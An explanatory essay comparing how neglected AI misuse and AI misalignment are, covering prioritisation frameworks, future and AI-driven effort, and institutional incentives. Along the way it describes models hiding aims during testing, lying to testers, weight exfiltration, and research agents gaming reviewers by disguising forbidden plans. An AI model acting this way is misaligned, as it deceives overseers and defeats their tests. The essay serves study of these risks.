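# Present neglect and expected future effort in choosing between AI misuse and AI misalignment

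## What makes an AI risk neglected, and how do misuse and misalignment differ?

Misuse and misalignment are two of the main ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. In misuse, people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, and the system does what they ask. In misalignment, an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A researcher with one year to spend, or a funder with one grant to give, could put it into stopping AI models from helping someone build a biological weapon or into finding out whether a model has aims of its own that it hides during testing, but not both.

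Many people who face this choice use the rule of thumb that, other things being equal, it is better to work on a problem that few others are working on. The rule is common in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. It is difficult to apply to AI because governments and companies may put far more effort into one of these risks later than they do now.

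### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

The rule is one part of a larger framework. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, created the first version, and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good, published a more exact one in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Someone choosing between problems wants to know the marginal value of their contribution, meaning the good done by one more year of work or one more dollar, given everything that others already do. Nobody can estimate that directly for something like AI risk, so the framework splits it into factors that are easier to guess.

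Scale is how much better the world would be if the problem went away. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already gets. It matters because one more person increases the effort by 10% in a field of ten, but by only 0.1% in a field of a thousand. The marginal value is the product of these three factors.

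Neglectedness matters only as a guide to marginal value, and it is a usable guide only where returns diminish, meaning each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* illustrates this with fruit picking. The first person to reach a tree can quickly strip the low branches, but later pickers need a ladder and get less fruit for the same work. Something similar has happened in global health. In the 2000s, on one estimate that 80,000 Hours cites, wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. Large organisations such as Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries, have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes open to donors now cost around $3,000 per life saved.

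80,000 Hours thinks the returns to work on a problem are most plausibly logarithmic, which means that every doubling of effort produces about the same amount of progress. A problem that receives $1 billion a year needs another $1 billion for its next doubling, and a problem that receives $10 billion needs another $10 billion. If the two are otherwise alike, an extra dollar achieves ten times as much on the first. The common claim that "ten times as neglected" means "ten times as good to work on" comes from assuming this curve, but returns could diminish somewhat faster or slower.

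The numbers are rough. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points represent a factor of ten. It treats a gap of three points or less between two problems as a close call, and is reasonably confident only at four points. By that standard, a tenfold gap in effort isn't enough on its own to decide between misuse and misalignment; it would take roughly a hundredfold gap. Much smaller differences in headcount should carry little weight.

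Neglect can also be a misleading guide, because a problem can have too few people working on it. Saulius Šimčikas, looking for overlooked problems in animal welfare, found that almost nobody worked on baitfish or the rodents fed to pet snakes, which at first looked like an advantage. But as Šimčikas (2020) points out in *A cause can be too neglected*, the first person in such a field has no experts to learn from. They probably have to start an organisation in which everyone is a beginner and persuade donors to care about something the donors have never heard of. The work may achieve very little in its first year and a good deal in its fifth, so returns rise before they start to fall. 80,000 Hours suggests that this can happen when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. Misalignment has well over that number, though some narrower AI problems do not.

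A field can also be neglected for good reason. If other funders were well informed and wanted the same things as the person choosing, they would already have moved their money to wherever the next dollar did the most good, and any field they left empty would be one where work was hopeless. 80,000 Hours accepts this point and says that neglectedness is a good sign only if others stay away for bad reasons. One bad reason for neglecting AI catastrophe is that much of what is at stake belongs to future generations, who can't vote or buy anything. That explains why the whole area might get too little effort, but not why misalignment should get less than misuse, or the reverse.

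### Two risks with different adversaries

Misuse and misalignment differ most clearly in who has the bad intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan to prevent severe harm from AI systems that match highly skilled people across most non-physical tasks. It treats misuse as cases where the user is the adversary, for example when a hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system itself, for example when it gives its human overseers confident answers that survive scrutiny but that it knows are wrong.

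They draw the line there because the defences differ. To prevent misuse, a developer tries to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands by guarding the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and limiting the riskiest uses to vetted customers. To protect against misalignment, a developer first tries to train a model that does what people want. In case that fails, the developer also treats the model as an untrusted insider, as a bank might treat an employee it suspects of fraud. Both sets of defences include monitoring and access control, so some of the work protects against both risks, and a count of people working on misalignment will include some who are also working on misuse.

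Shah and colleagues at DeepMind define misuse a little more narrowly than this report does, since they require the user to act against the developer's wishes. Their definition would exclude a government that built its own system and used it against its neighbours, although the system would be doing exactly what people asked of it. It makes more sense to include such cases. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* covers states as well as terrorists and other non-state groups that might use AI-developed weapons.

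Some harms fit neither category. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, adds incompetence as a third. His *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Such a system can still fail, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs repair. Shah and colleagues also set aside "structural" risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems and which no change to any one of them would have prevented.

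Other cases combine misuse and misalignment. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights out of the developer's computers, in which case both kinds of defence matter.

Reducing misalignment may also increase the risk of misuse, because a system that reliably does what its user wants will do so even for a user who wants something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they also argue that alignment methods without this side effect are possible. If they are right about current techniques, a year of successful work on misalignment could make misuse a bigger problem, and someone who scores the two problems separately will miss that.

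### Neglected compared with what?

Nobody has published a good count of how many people work on AI misuse and how many on misalignment. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised an earlier estimate of 300 full-time workers to 400, but this covers all existential risks from AI (risks of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). More recently, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* put the number working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000, with only tens of people on many of the other risks. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by 80,000 Hours in early 2026, put the total for the most important challenges from AI at "only a few thousand people".

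A reader asked Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, how the total divides between misalignment, misuse and the rest. Todd answered that the organisation had commissioned newer estimates but that they were still unpublished. From his own knowledge of the field, he was "pretty confident" that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, worked on misalignment. That is somewhat more than the figure of 1,000, and the difference may be due to who counts as working on the problem. It changes the score above by only about a point, so not much should depend on it.

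Work on misuse is harder to count than work on misalignment because it overlaps with other fields. Someone who works on detecting engineered viruses early also helps protect against a terrorist who designed a virus with an AI model's help, whether or not they think of themselves as working on AI. The same is true of much ordinary computer security. 80,000 Hours lists loss of control (roughly, the misalignment risk) among its "core problems" and catastrophic AI misuse among its "emerging priorities", but it also lists engineered pandemics as a core problem, so these categories don't show that misuse is a newer field with fewer people working in it.

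80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort. It usually accounts for indirect effort under tractability rather than neglectedness, reasoning that doubling the direct effort will solve less if others have already tried the promising approaches from a neighbouring field. Counting indirect effort under neglectedness, discounted for how poorly it targets the problem, should give about the same answer. But mixing the two methods would bias the comparison. For instance, counting every security budget as effort against misuse, but only dedicated alignment researchers as effort against misalignment, would make misuse look crowded even if it weren't.

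Even with perfect counts, people would disagree about when a risk stops being neglected, because they use different benchmarks. The weakest benchmark is that more people work on the risk than before. AI risk as a whole easily meets it, since the number of people working on it grew from about 400 to a few thousand in roughly three years, if the two estimates cover similar enough work to compare.

A much more demanding benchmark is the effort devoted to other public problems of similar size, usually climate change. According to 80,000 Hours, philanthropists alone spent around $6–10 billion on it in 2024, and most governments have signed binding treaties. Climate work also employs many engineers, officials and lawyers who don't regard their jobs as altruistic. A few thousand specialists is far less than that. Whether misuse comes any closer depends mostly on how much of the world's security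 and biodefence spending should be counted.

Measuring neglectedness against the effort that would be "enough to solve the problem" mixes up the amount of effort with the difficulty of the task. A small team might solve an easy problem, while a hundred thousand people could work on a hard one without solving it. It is clearer to use neglectedness to mean only the resources devoted to a problem, and to treat the chance of success separately.

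None of these benchmarks quite settles the choice for the researcher with one year. Misalignment could be far less neglected than it was in 2023 and still be the best use of the year. If its combined importance and tractability were ten times that of misuse, then on the logarithmic assumption it would stay the better choice until it had ten times as much effort behind it. The researcher has to compare the marginal value of the two options, and that depends on which effort the researcher counts.

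The right period over which to count spending depends on the kind of solution. A malaria net lasts about two years, so the relevant figure for nets is what donors spend within those two years. A malaria vaccine needs inventing only once, so the relevant figure, as 80,000 Hours notes, is all spending over the whole history of the research. A lasting method for aligning AI systems seems more like the vaccine, while defence against misuse probably resembles both, since attackers adapt. 80,000 Hours admits that it has no general way of handling problems that will receive much more effort in future than they do today. It advises against giving any problem an extremely high score for neglect, and says that one can try to consider where resources are heading.

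The resulting dispute is over whether to compare misuse and misalignment by the effort going into addressing each today or by all the effort that will come in time to help, including what governments, firms and security agencies have yet to contribute.

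## Should effort that has not yet arrived count?

Suppose Nadja's parents care equally about all their descendants, however distant. They can pay for a university education for either Nadja or a descendant who won't be born for centuries. They already give Nadja plenty of support, while nobody is doing anything for the descendant. The descendant's education therefore looks much more neglected, and they put the money aside for it.

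This example comes from an online discussion of longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should strongly influence what people do now. Nadja's parents have forgotten that the descendant will have parents of her own, who will also want to educate her. They are comparing a need centuries from now with only this year's effort to meet it.

People who work on catastrophic risks can easily make the same mistake. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the body responsible for the international ban on biological weapons had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than the average McDonald's restaurant. But the risk from such weapons spans the century, and governments will set many more budgets in that time. If they spend a hundred times as much before the most dangerous decade, the 2020 figure is a poor guide to how much good one more dollar does.

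Nadja's parents might still have a good reason to help the descendant. If the family is about to sell the only farm that could pay her fees, the descendant's parents won't be able to buy it back. Nadja's parents should take those later parents' help into account, but they can't rely on it for everything.

It is hard to account for future effort with numbers. Comparing spending per decade with risk per decade works well enough if both stay constant, but for AI neither does. The chance of catastrophe this year is far lower than the chance over several decades, and spending is growing. The alternative is to estimate marginal value directly. In 2019 the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill guessed that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the AI catastrophes that would otherwise occur. They put the chance of such a catastrophe this century at no less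 than 0.1%, so the money would reduce the risk by at least 0.001 percentage points. Because the estimate covers only catastrophes that would otherwise occur, it excludes any that somebody else would have prevented later. But working out how many to exclude still requires a forecast of what everybody else will do, which was the original difficulty.

80,000 Hours has no general way to score future effort, but someone choosing between misuse and misalignment only needs to know whether one of them will get disproportionately more of it. If effort on both grows tenfold in time to help, both become less neglected by the same factor and the choice between them stays the same.

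Even a perfect forecast of resources would still have to be translated into marginal value. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, distinguishes three meanings of "neglectedness": that more resources would allow more promising projects to go ahead, that the speaker cares about a cause much more than society does, or that few people and dollars are going into it. Only the first bears directly on marginal value. Most people use the other two because they are easier to measure, and then have to translate the answer into marginal value. Oesterheld argues that this translation is difficult because the curves of diminishing returns differ in scale and shape between problems. Ten million dollars might exhaust the good opportunities in one field but only a small fraction of those in another.

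Oesterheld also lists future contributions, where to draw the boundary of a cause, and double counting as complications. Double counting is a real danger with misuse. Someone would subtract the same government effort twice if they lowered their estimate of the scale of misuse because governments will probably deal with most of it, and then lowered their estimate of its neglectedness because governments will spend so much on it.

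### When later work can replace work done now

Future effort can replace present effort only if the work can wait. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord gives one reason to wait and four reasons to start early.

The reason to wait is that people foresee the distant future poorly. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may later discover that another part of AI was more dangerous, that regulation would have done more good, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to do the same work anyway. A researcher in 2014 who wanted to catch AI systems hiding their aims couldn't have practised reading the reasoning that a language model writes out before it acts, because no such models existed. Ord now considers this readable reasoning an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety, as he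 told Wiblin (2026) in a podcast interview. In 2014 he thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later.

The opposite is true of work that changes what everyone else does, which Ord calls course setting. For example, AI companies might be spending most of their misuse budgets on training models to refuse dangerous requests when stolen weights are more likely to lead to disaster. A study showing this in 2026 can redirect four more years of spending than the same study in 2030.

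Skills are also worth acquiring early, because people can use them every year afterwards. Ord calls this self-improvement, and he includes anything that permanently raises what a person or organisation can do and needs little upkeep. A government team that learns in 2026 how to test whether a model helps novices make pathogens can apply the skill to every model that follows.

Growth can matter even more. Ord estimated that an hour spent early on movement building, or persuading others to join the work, could well produce a hundred hours of work later. This growth levels off once the most interested people have joined, and growing too fast may change a movement's values or make it collapse. But the growth can be substantial. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord recalls that when he met the researcher Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord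 didn't know what the words meant. Hundreds of people now work in that field, and many governments want their advice. So some of the later effort that a person might rely on exists only because somebody recruited people early.

Finally, some work has to happen in sequence. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and Ord calls the number of such steps serial depth. Researchers developing a new way to align AI systems may have to form a theory, test it on small models and then on large ones, and check whether the result survives further training. If each step takes a year, a thousand extra researchers who arrive in the last year can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this consideration, because the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

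On balance, Ord's 2014 essay recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth in the following decade, and most of the direct research later. He allowed exceptions for direct research that shows whether a risk is real, or that gives a subject enough academic credibility to attract mainstream researchers. One reader wanted more exceptions, arguing that interesting research is a better way to attract people who want to do research than talk about research, which attracts people who like to talk.

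Another reader suggested that early work counts for more because the field is small and each person contributes a larger share. A third replied that if an early researcher takes the easy problems, later researchers are left with harder ones and achieve less, which cancels out the early researcher's advantage. This reply is the core of the case for counting future effort, but it is correct only if the later researchers would come even without the early work to attract them, and if they all arrive in time.

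How likely future effort is to arrive too late depends on the deadline. In 2014 Ord used a survey of AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers. That left 25 to 35 years. His own median is now 2038 for what he calls transformative AI, which could take over the world if misaligned and would at least double the pace of science. He described that date to Wiblin as the deadline for alignment. But he is very uncertain about it, and in March 2026 his 80% interval ran from 3 years to 100. With less time left, nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait than it was in 2014.

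Ord gives about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. He uses this to defend slow projects, since a book that needs five years to have an effect still keeps 80% of its value. The same estimate can be applied to outside help that needs five years. Suppose a problem gets one unit of effort today, and mainstream actors will add nine more that only become useful after five years. If returns are logarithmic, a little extra effort now is worth a tenth as much if the nine units arrive before transformative AI as it is if they don't. Its expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28, compared with 0.1 for someone who takes the help for granted and 1 for someone who ignores it.

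Ord expects AI safety and governance to be less neglected later, and counts this as a reason to do direct work now. He thinks this reason sometimes matters more than the chance that the work comes too late. It applies to both misuse and misalignment, but their deadlines may differ. People could cause a catastrophe with AI that is still too weak to take over the world. EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* argues generally for favouring nearer risks, because only people alive now can act on them, while others can deal with the later ones. If misuse becomes catastrophic first, this argument favours working on misuse, even though fewer people may be working on misalignment.

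### Leaving the work to AI

Some of the future effort will come from AI systems. *Neglectedness should account for AI labour*, a short comment on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, argues for counting all the effort that would go into a problem if the person choosing did nothing, including AI labour. Its example is infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain infinite amounts of good or bad. Hardly anybody works on it, but future AI might solve it, and nothing terrible seems to happen if it has to wait. The comment therefore suggests replacing "neglected" with "non-puntable", meaning that the problem can't be left for later, and lists four features that can make a problem non-puntable. These features apply differently to the two problems in the opening choice: stopping a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, and finding out whether a model has aims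 that it hides during testing.

The simplest feature is a deadline. Testers have to evaluate a model before its release, and AI labour that arrives afterwards can't help with that release. Bioweapon safeguards have this deadline, and it is absolute if the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them. The search for hidden aims may have an earlier deadline, because a misaligned model could do damage as soon as its developer lets it run experiments or write code inside the company, which may be months before any customer uses it.

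A problem may instead need a solution before AI reaches a certain level of capability. If developers must monitor a model's written reasoning to use human-level AI safely, they can't wait for human-level AI to invent the monitoring. The search for hidden aims fits this description fully, because the systems best able to help are the ones under suspicion. Bioweapon safeguards fit it to a lesser degree. Developers need them before a model has enough knowledge to be dangerous, but the model isn't the adversary, so a well-behaved model that would be dangerous in a terrorist's hands can still screen other people's requests for its developer.

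AI may also turn out to be useless for a task, either because it lacks the ability or because nobody can trust the result. The LessWrong comment gives the example of macrostrategy (roughly, the study of what humanity's overall priorities should be), which AI seems bad at. An AI system could write filters that block questions about pathogens, but people would still have to persuade governments to regulate the companies that sell DNA. For hidden aims, the main problem is trusting the result. A model's report that its successor has no hidden aims is weak evidence unless somebody has already established that the first model is honest.

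Lastly, AI might be able to solve a problem but never be asked to, because the problem is hard to see, low in status, taboo or against the developer's interests. A company has obvious reasons to use its AI to improve bioweapon safeguards, since it doesn't want its product to help with an attack. It has weaker reasons to keep looking for hidden aims in a model that passes every test and sells well. This is a guess about incentives, and a company that feared its own models would assign the work anyway.

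So work on hidden aims looks harder to postpone on three of the four features, though bioweapon safeguards may be needed sooner. But misalignment includes many problems besides hidden aims, and AI labour has already made progress on some of them.

### What automated researchers have done so far

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has tested whether AI can do alignment research. In an earlier experiment in 2026, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers. The team ran the experiment because the field has many more promising ideas than researchers to pursue them, a shortage that AI labour could relieve.

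The larger test came in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), power seeking, and reward hacking (exploiting a loophole in how people score the model rather than doing what they want).

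For each behaviour, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard. The agents weren't allowed to train on benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and another copy of Claude checked their code for violations. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

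The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect, has closed 75% of the gap. The agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one score fails to improve, so an agent couldn't win by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

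The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The gains mostly held up in adversarial conversations of one to five turns.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues admit that this comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent costs about $4 an hour, and the humans earned $150, so a developer can afford far more attempts from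 AI even if people have better ideas.

Another experiment comes closer to the real plan for leaving alignment to AI, in which each generation helps align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training. However, Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it was improving, and the researchers measured only the ten behaviours it was trying to fix.

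A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agents reran an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but in some they imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the cheating produced a winning method. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

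The main limitation is that the agents need something to measure, so they can't work on a failure so new or rare that nobody has written a test for it. The researchers also did not check whether the gains survive long further training on other tasks. They expect harder failures to show up only when models work for days at a time, which would make each experiment slow and could leave alignment progressing more slowly than capability. A revised version of the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which drops "reliably" and describes the result better.

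So the study is good evidence that AI labour can take over the measurable part of alignment. A person who plans to spend 2027 looking for a better way to reduce sycophancy should expect a lot of competition from cheap AI labour. The study is much weaker evidence about hidden aims, because its deception tests catch a model that lies under pressure, not one that behaves well in every test because it detects that it is being tested. The study also doesn't favour leaving misalignment rather than misuse to AI, because the agents reduced a misuse problem as well. One of the ten behaviours was giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help out of a model.

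Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute doubt that success on measurable tasks will extend to tasks that can't be measured. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that AI systems doing research could produce a convincing but wrong case that the next model is safe, even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work. Someone eventually has to judge what the test results imply about behaviour in situations too dangerous to test. Human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, so training AI to satisfy human judges will leave the errors they are worst at noticing.

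The evidence from separate tests also has to be combined. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a hidden aim. The chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000 if the tests fail independently, but it could be as high as 1 in 10 if they share a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more shared blind spots than human research, because many of the researchers will be copies of the same model. In physics, later experiments expose such errors, as they did with the nineteenth-century belief that an ether carried light, but in alignment the error may not be exposed until a misaligned system is released.

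*Can we safely automate alignment research*, however, is fairly optimistic about one part of the work, "empirical alignment research", because it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues would answer that even ordinary-looking experiments are full of small judgement calls. Chen's agents don't settle this, since most of the judgements were built into their benchmarks. But the optimistic essay also warns that AI good enough to automate science in general may arrive too late, after rapid AI progress has used up most of the time for alignment research.

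### Which problems can wait for better AI?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse address this question for a much wider range of problems in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect that AI capable of doing research will compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, bringing new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and AI systems whose own welfare might matter. They argue that these challenges "cannot always be delegated to future AI systems", even if superintelligent AI will be able to help with all of them.

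Some problems arrive before the effort that could solve them. Some opportunities to act close early, some work takes a long time to finish, and some outcomes depend on precedents that early decisions set. It can also be easier to agree on fair rules while nobody knows who will benefit from them. Most of this applies to misuse. A new weapon might become available before any AI capable of defending against it, and countries may find it easier to agree on limits before one of them has a lead. Misalignment has an additional problem, because we would have to align a superintelligence before we could leave alignment to it. At best, a series of weaker systems could each do part of the work, which is the plan that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

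MacAskill and Moorhouse also treat the date and quality of AI help as changeable. People might be able to bring the help forward, make it better suited to the problem, or give it to different people. They suggest raising awareness early so that decision-makers need less time to catch up at critical moments.

Future effort should make a problem count as less neglected only if it will arrive in time, fits the problem and could not be obtained sooner. Otherwise, a security agency's 2030 budget would count as effort to prevent an attack in 2028, and a thousand automated researchers improving benchmark scores would count as a thousand people looking for hidden aims in AI systems.

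It also matters, though less obviously, whether the effort could come sooner. If a year of work now would bring the agency's 2030 budget forward to 2028, the two extra years of protection count among the benefits of that work. Someone who treats the 2030 date as fixed will conclude that others will handle the problem, and overlook that bringing the date forward is one of the most useful things they could do.

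## Why might misuse draw mainstream effort while misalignment does not?

Suppose governments spend heavily on preventing misuse before the worst attacks become possible, but largely ignore misalignment until a dangerous system is beyond anyone's control. Misalignment would then be the more neglected risk, even if equal numbers of people worked on each today. Some people who work on AI catastrophe focus on misalignment because they expect roughly this.

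They usually state only part of their reasoning. Reconstructed in full, the argument goes:

1. People who misuse AI will cause visible harm early, and small harms will come before large ones.
2. Police, intelligence services, and biosecurity and cybersecurity agencies already have the authority and the money to stop people causing such harm.
3. Once the harm is visible, these bodies will therefore put much more effort into misuse, in time to prevent the worst of it.
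4. A misaligned AI system may cause no clear harm until it is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, because it may behave well whenever people test it.
5. No established agency has the job of preventing misalignment.
6. Mainstream effort on misalignment will therefore arrive late, or will only treat the symptoms.

If all of this is true, an extra year of work probably does more good on misalignment, unless misuse is a much larger problem or much easier to reduce.

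### Crimes that police already understand

The key claim of *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, an essay on LessWrong, is that AI should become useful to criminals well before it becomes dangerous of its own accord. A person who misuses AI supplies the motive and the plan and needs the system only for the steps they can't manage alone, whereas a misaligned system has to supply everything itself. The essay argues that misalignment becomes a serious problem only when people can no longer thoroughly check what an AI system produces. For example, nobody seriously worries that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, is hiding hypnotic patterns in its pictures to control people's behavior, though in principle it could be.

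The essay uses this claim to argue that misalignment is not the main thing to worry about. The claim can support either conclusion, because early harm makes misuse more urgent but also gives other people more time to respond to it.

Societies respond best to harm that repeats. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observe that societies typically adapt to the dangers of new technologies over time. Collisions between cars and pedestrians rose and then fell, and so did smoking. Both harms recurred, so officials could count them, change a speed limit or a tobacco tax, and see whether the numbers fell. Neither is misuse, though, since drivers rarely mean to hit anyone. People can learn from repeated harm whether or not anyone intended it, and they would presumably learn from misaligned AI too if it failed often and in small ways.

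Misuse doesn't always cause small harms before large ones either. Someone who wants to do enormous damage through cybercrime probably has to query an AI model a huge number of times and attack many targets, so victims and the developer will probably notice while the total damage is still limited. But a terrorist who wants to start a pandemic has to succeed only once. The argument is therefore more convincing for cybercrime than for biological weapons, the misuse that many people fear most.

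Misuse also involves a culprit whom the authorities can pursue. When members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, police could recognize the attack as a crime without a new theory of technology. Fraud, hacking and murder are illegal whether or not the criminal used a chatbot, and the officers who investigate them already have salaries and legal powers. Voters also understand that terrorists are dangerous, so a minister can ask for money to stop them using AI without first having to explain the threat.

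But an agency with a mandate to prevent misuse may lack the skills to do it. Detectives who are good at tracing poisoners may not know how to stop someone copying a model's weights, or how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. If their budget triples after an attack, they may hire more detectives, which would count as a large increase in effort on misuse but do little for the parts of the problem that only an AI developer can fix. The historical record is also mixed on whether visible harm leads to lasting protection.

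### A problem without an owner

Harm from misalignment has no obvious culprit, which makes it hard to campaign for tougher criminal sentences. If an AI agent does harm that nobody asked for, the fault could lie with the developer, with the customer who gave it access to a computer system, or with some feature of its training that neither noticed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that policymakers and the AI industry each rely on the other to keep AI under control. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), part of the book's online supplement, they recall meeting many policymakers in Washington who believed that AI companies had their systems under control, while people in the industry told them that regulation would fix the problem. They also describe Google's chief executive as saying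 that the underlying risk of human extinction is "pretty high", but that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it.

These are two campaigners' impressions from their own meetings up to August 2025, so they are weak evidence about what most officials think. Some people in government do work on misalignment, including Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute. But misalignment has no institution comparable to a police force, with thousands of staff and a budget that legislators renew each year without debating whether the threat exists.

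Even developers who respond promptly to misalignment may fix the wrong problem. Suppose a model lies to its testers about a file it deleted. The developer can train it on similar tests until it stops lying in them. If the model lied because of a simple flaw in its training, that may well solve the problem. If it lied to protect an aim of its own, the extra training might remove the aim, or it might teach the model to recognise such tests and behave well in them. The test scores would look the same whether the aim was removed or hidden. Defenders against misuse usually get better feedback, because when a criminal gets past a filter, there tends to be a victim who complains.

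### "No fire alarm"

Eight years before the book, Yudkowsky had argued more forcefully that action would come late. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argued that people will never get a clear signal that they are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students answered a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. In five out of eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. A student alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky's explanation is that everyone tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, so everyone sees calm faces and stays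 put.

A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. Yudkowsky argued that nothing will serve as a fire alarm for AGI, because people can always explain away an impressive result. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but mostly that a computer can play chess without being generally intelligent. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, the program that later mastered the board game Go, relied on much more general methods, but anyone could still reply that Go had turned out to be easier than expected.

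Yudkowsky didn't think experts could act as the alarm either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. Most of them had agreed that AGI was very far off, but after a silence, only two made tentative suggestions. He took this to mean that their confidence about the distant future didn't come from a worked-out model of progress.

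The *October 2017 Newsletter* of MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, quoted his conclusion that people who wait for certainty will act too late to help much in the best case, and in the average case won't act until it is essentially over.

The essay is about whether AGI is near, not whether an AI system has bad aims, but much of its reasoning carries over. A model that deceives its testers is an ambiguous sign, like the smoke under the door. One researcher may see evidence of a hidden aim where another sees a badly designed test, and a junior employee may not want to be the one who asks the company to delay a release. A terrorist attack leaves much less room for disagreement.

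Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied that people don't normally escape danger this way, even in fires. She found a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with a real fire alarm ringing. The person who was alone jumped up to investigate, but the one surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room. All ten people who died in a 1979 Woolworths fire had been in the store's restaurant, where some customers wanted to finish their meals and others had to be dragged out. A summary of her essay *Beyond fire alarms* lists climate change, the ozone hole, genetic engineering, COVID and nuclear weapons as dangers people took seriously without any single moment when worrying became acceptable.

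On Grace's account, evidence accumulates, a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, and others then find it easier to follow. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. She admits that the process doesn't seem clearly good enough for AI. But for someone choosing between the two risks, help that comes slowly but before the deadline is very different from no help.

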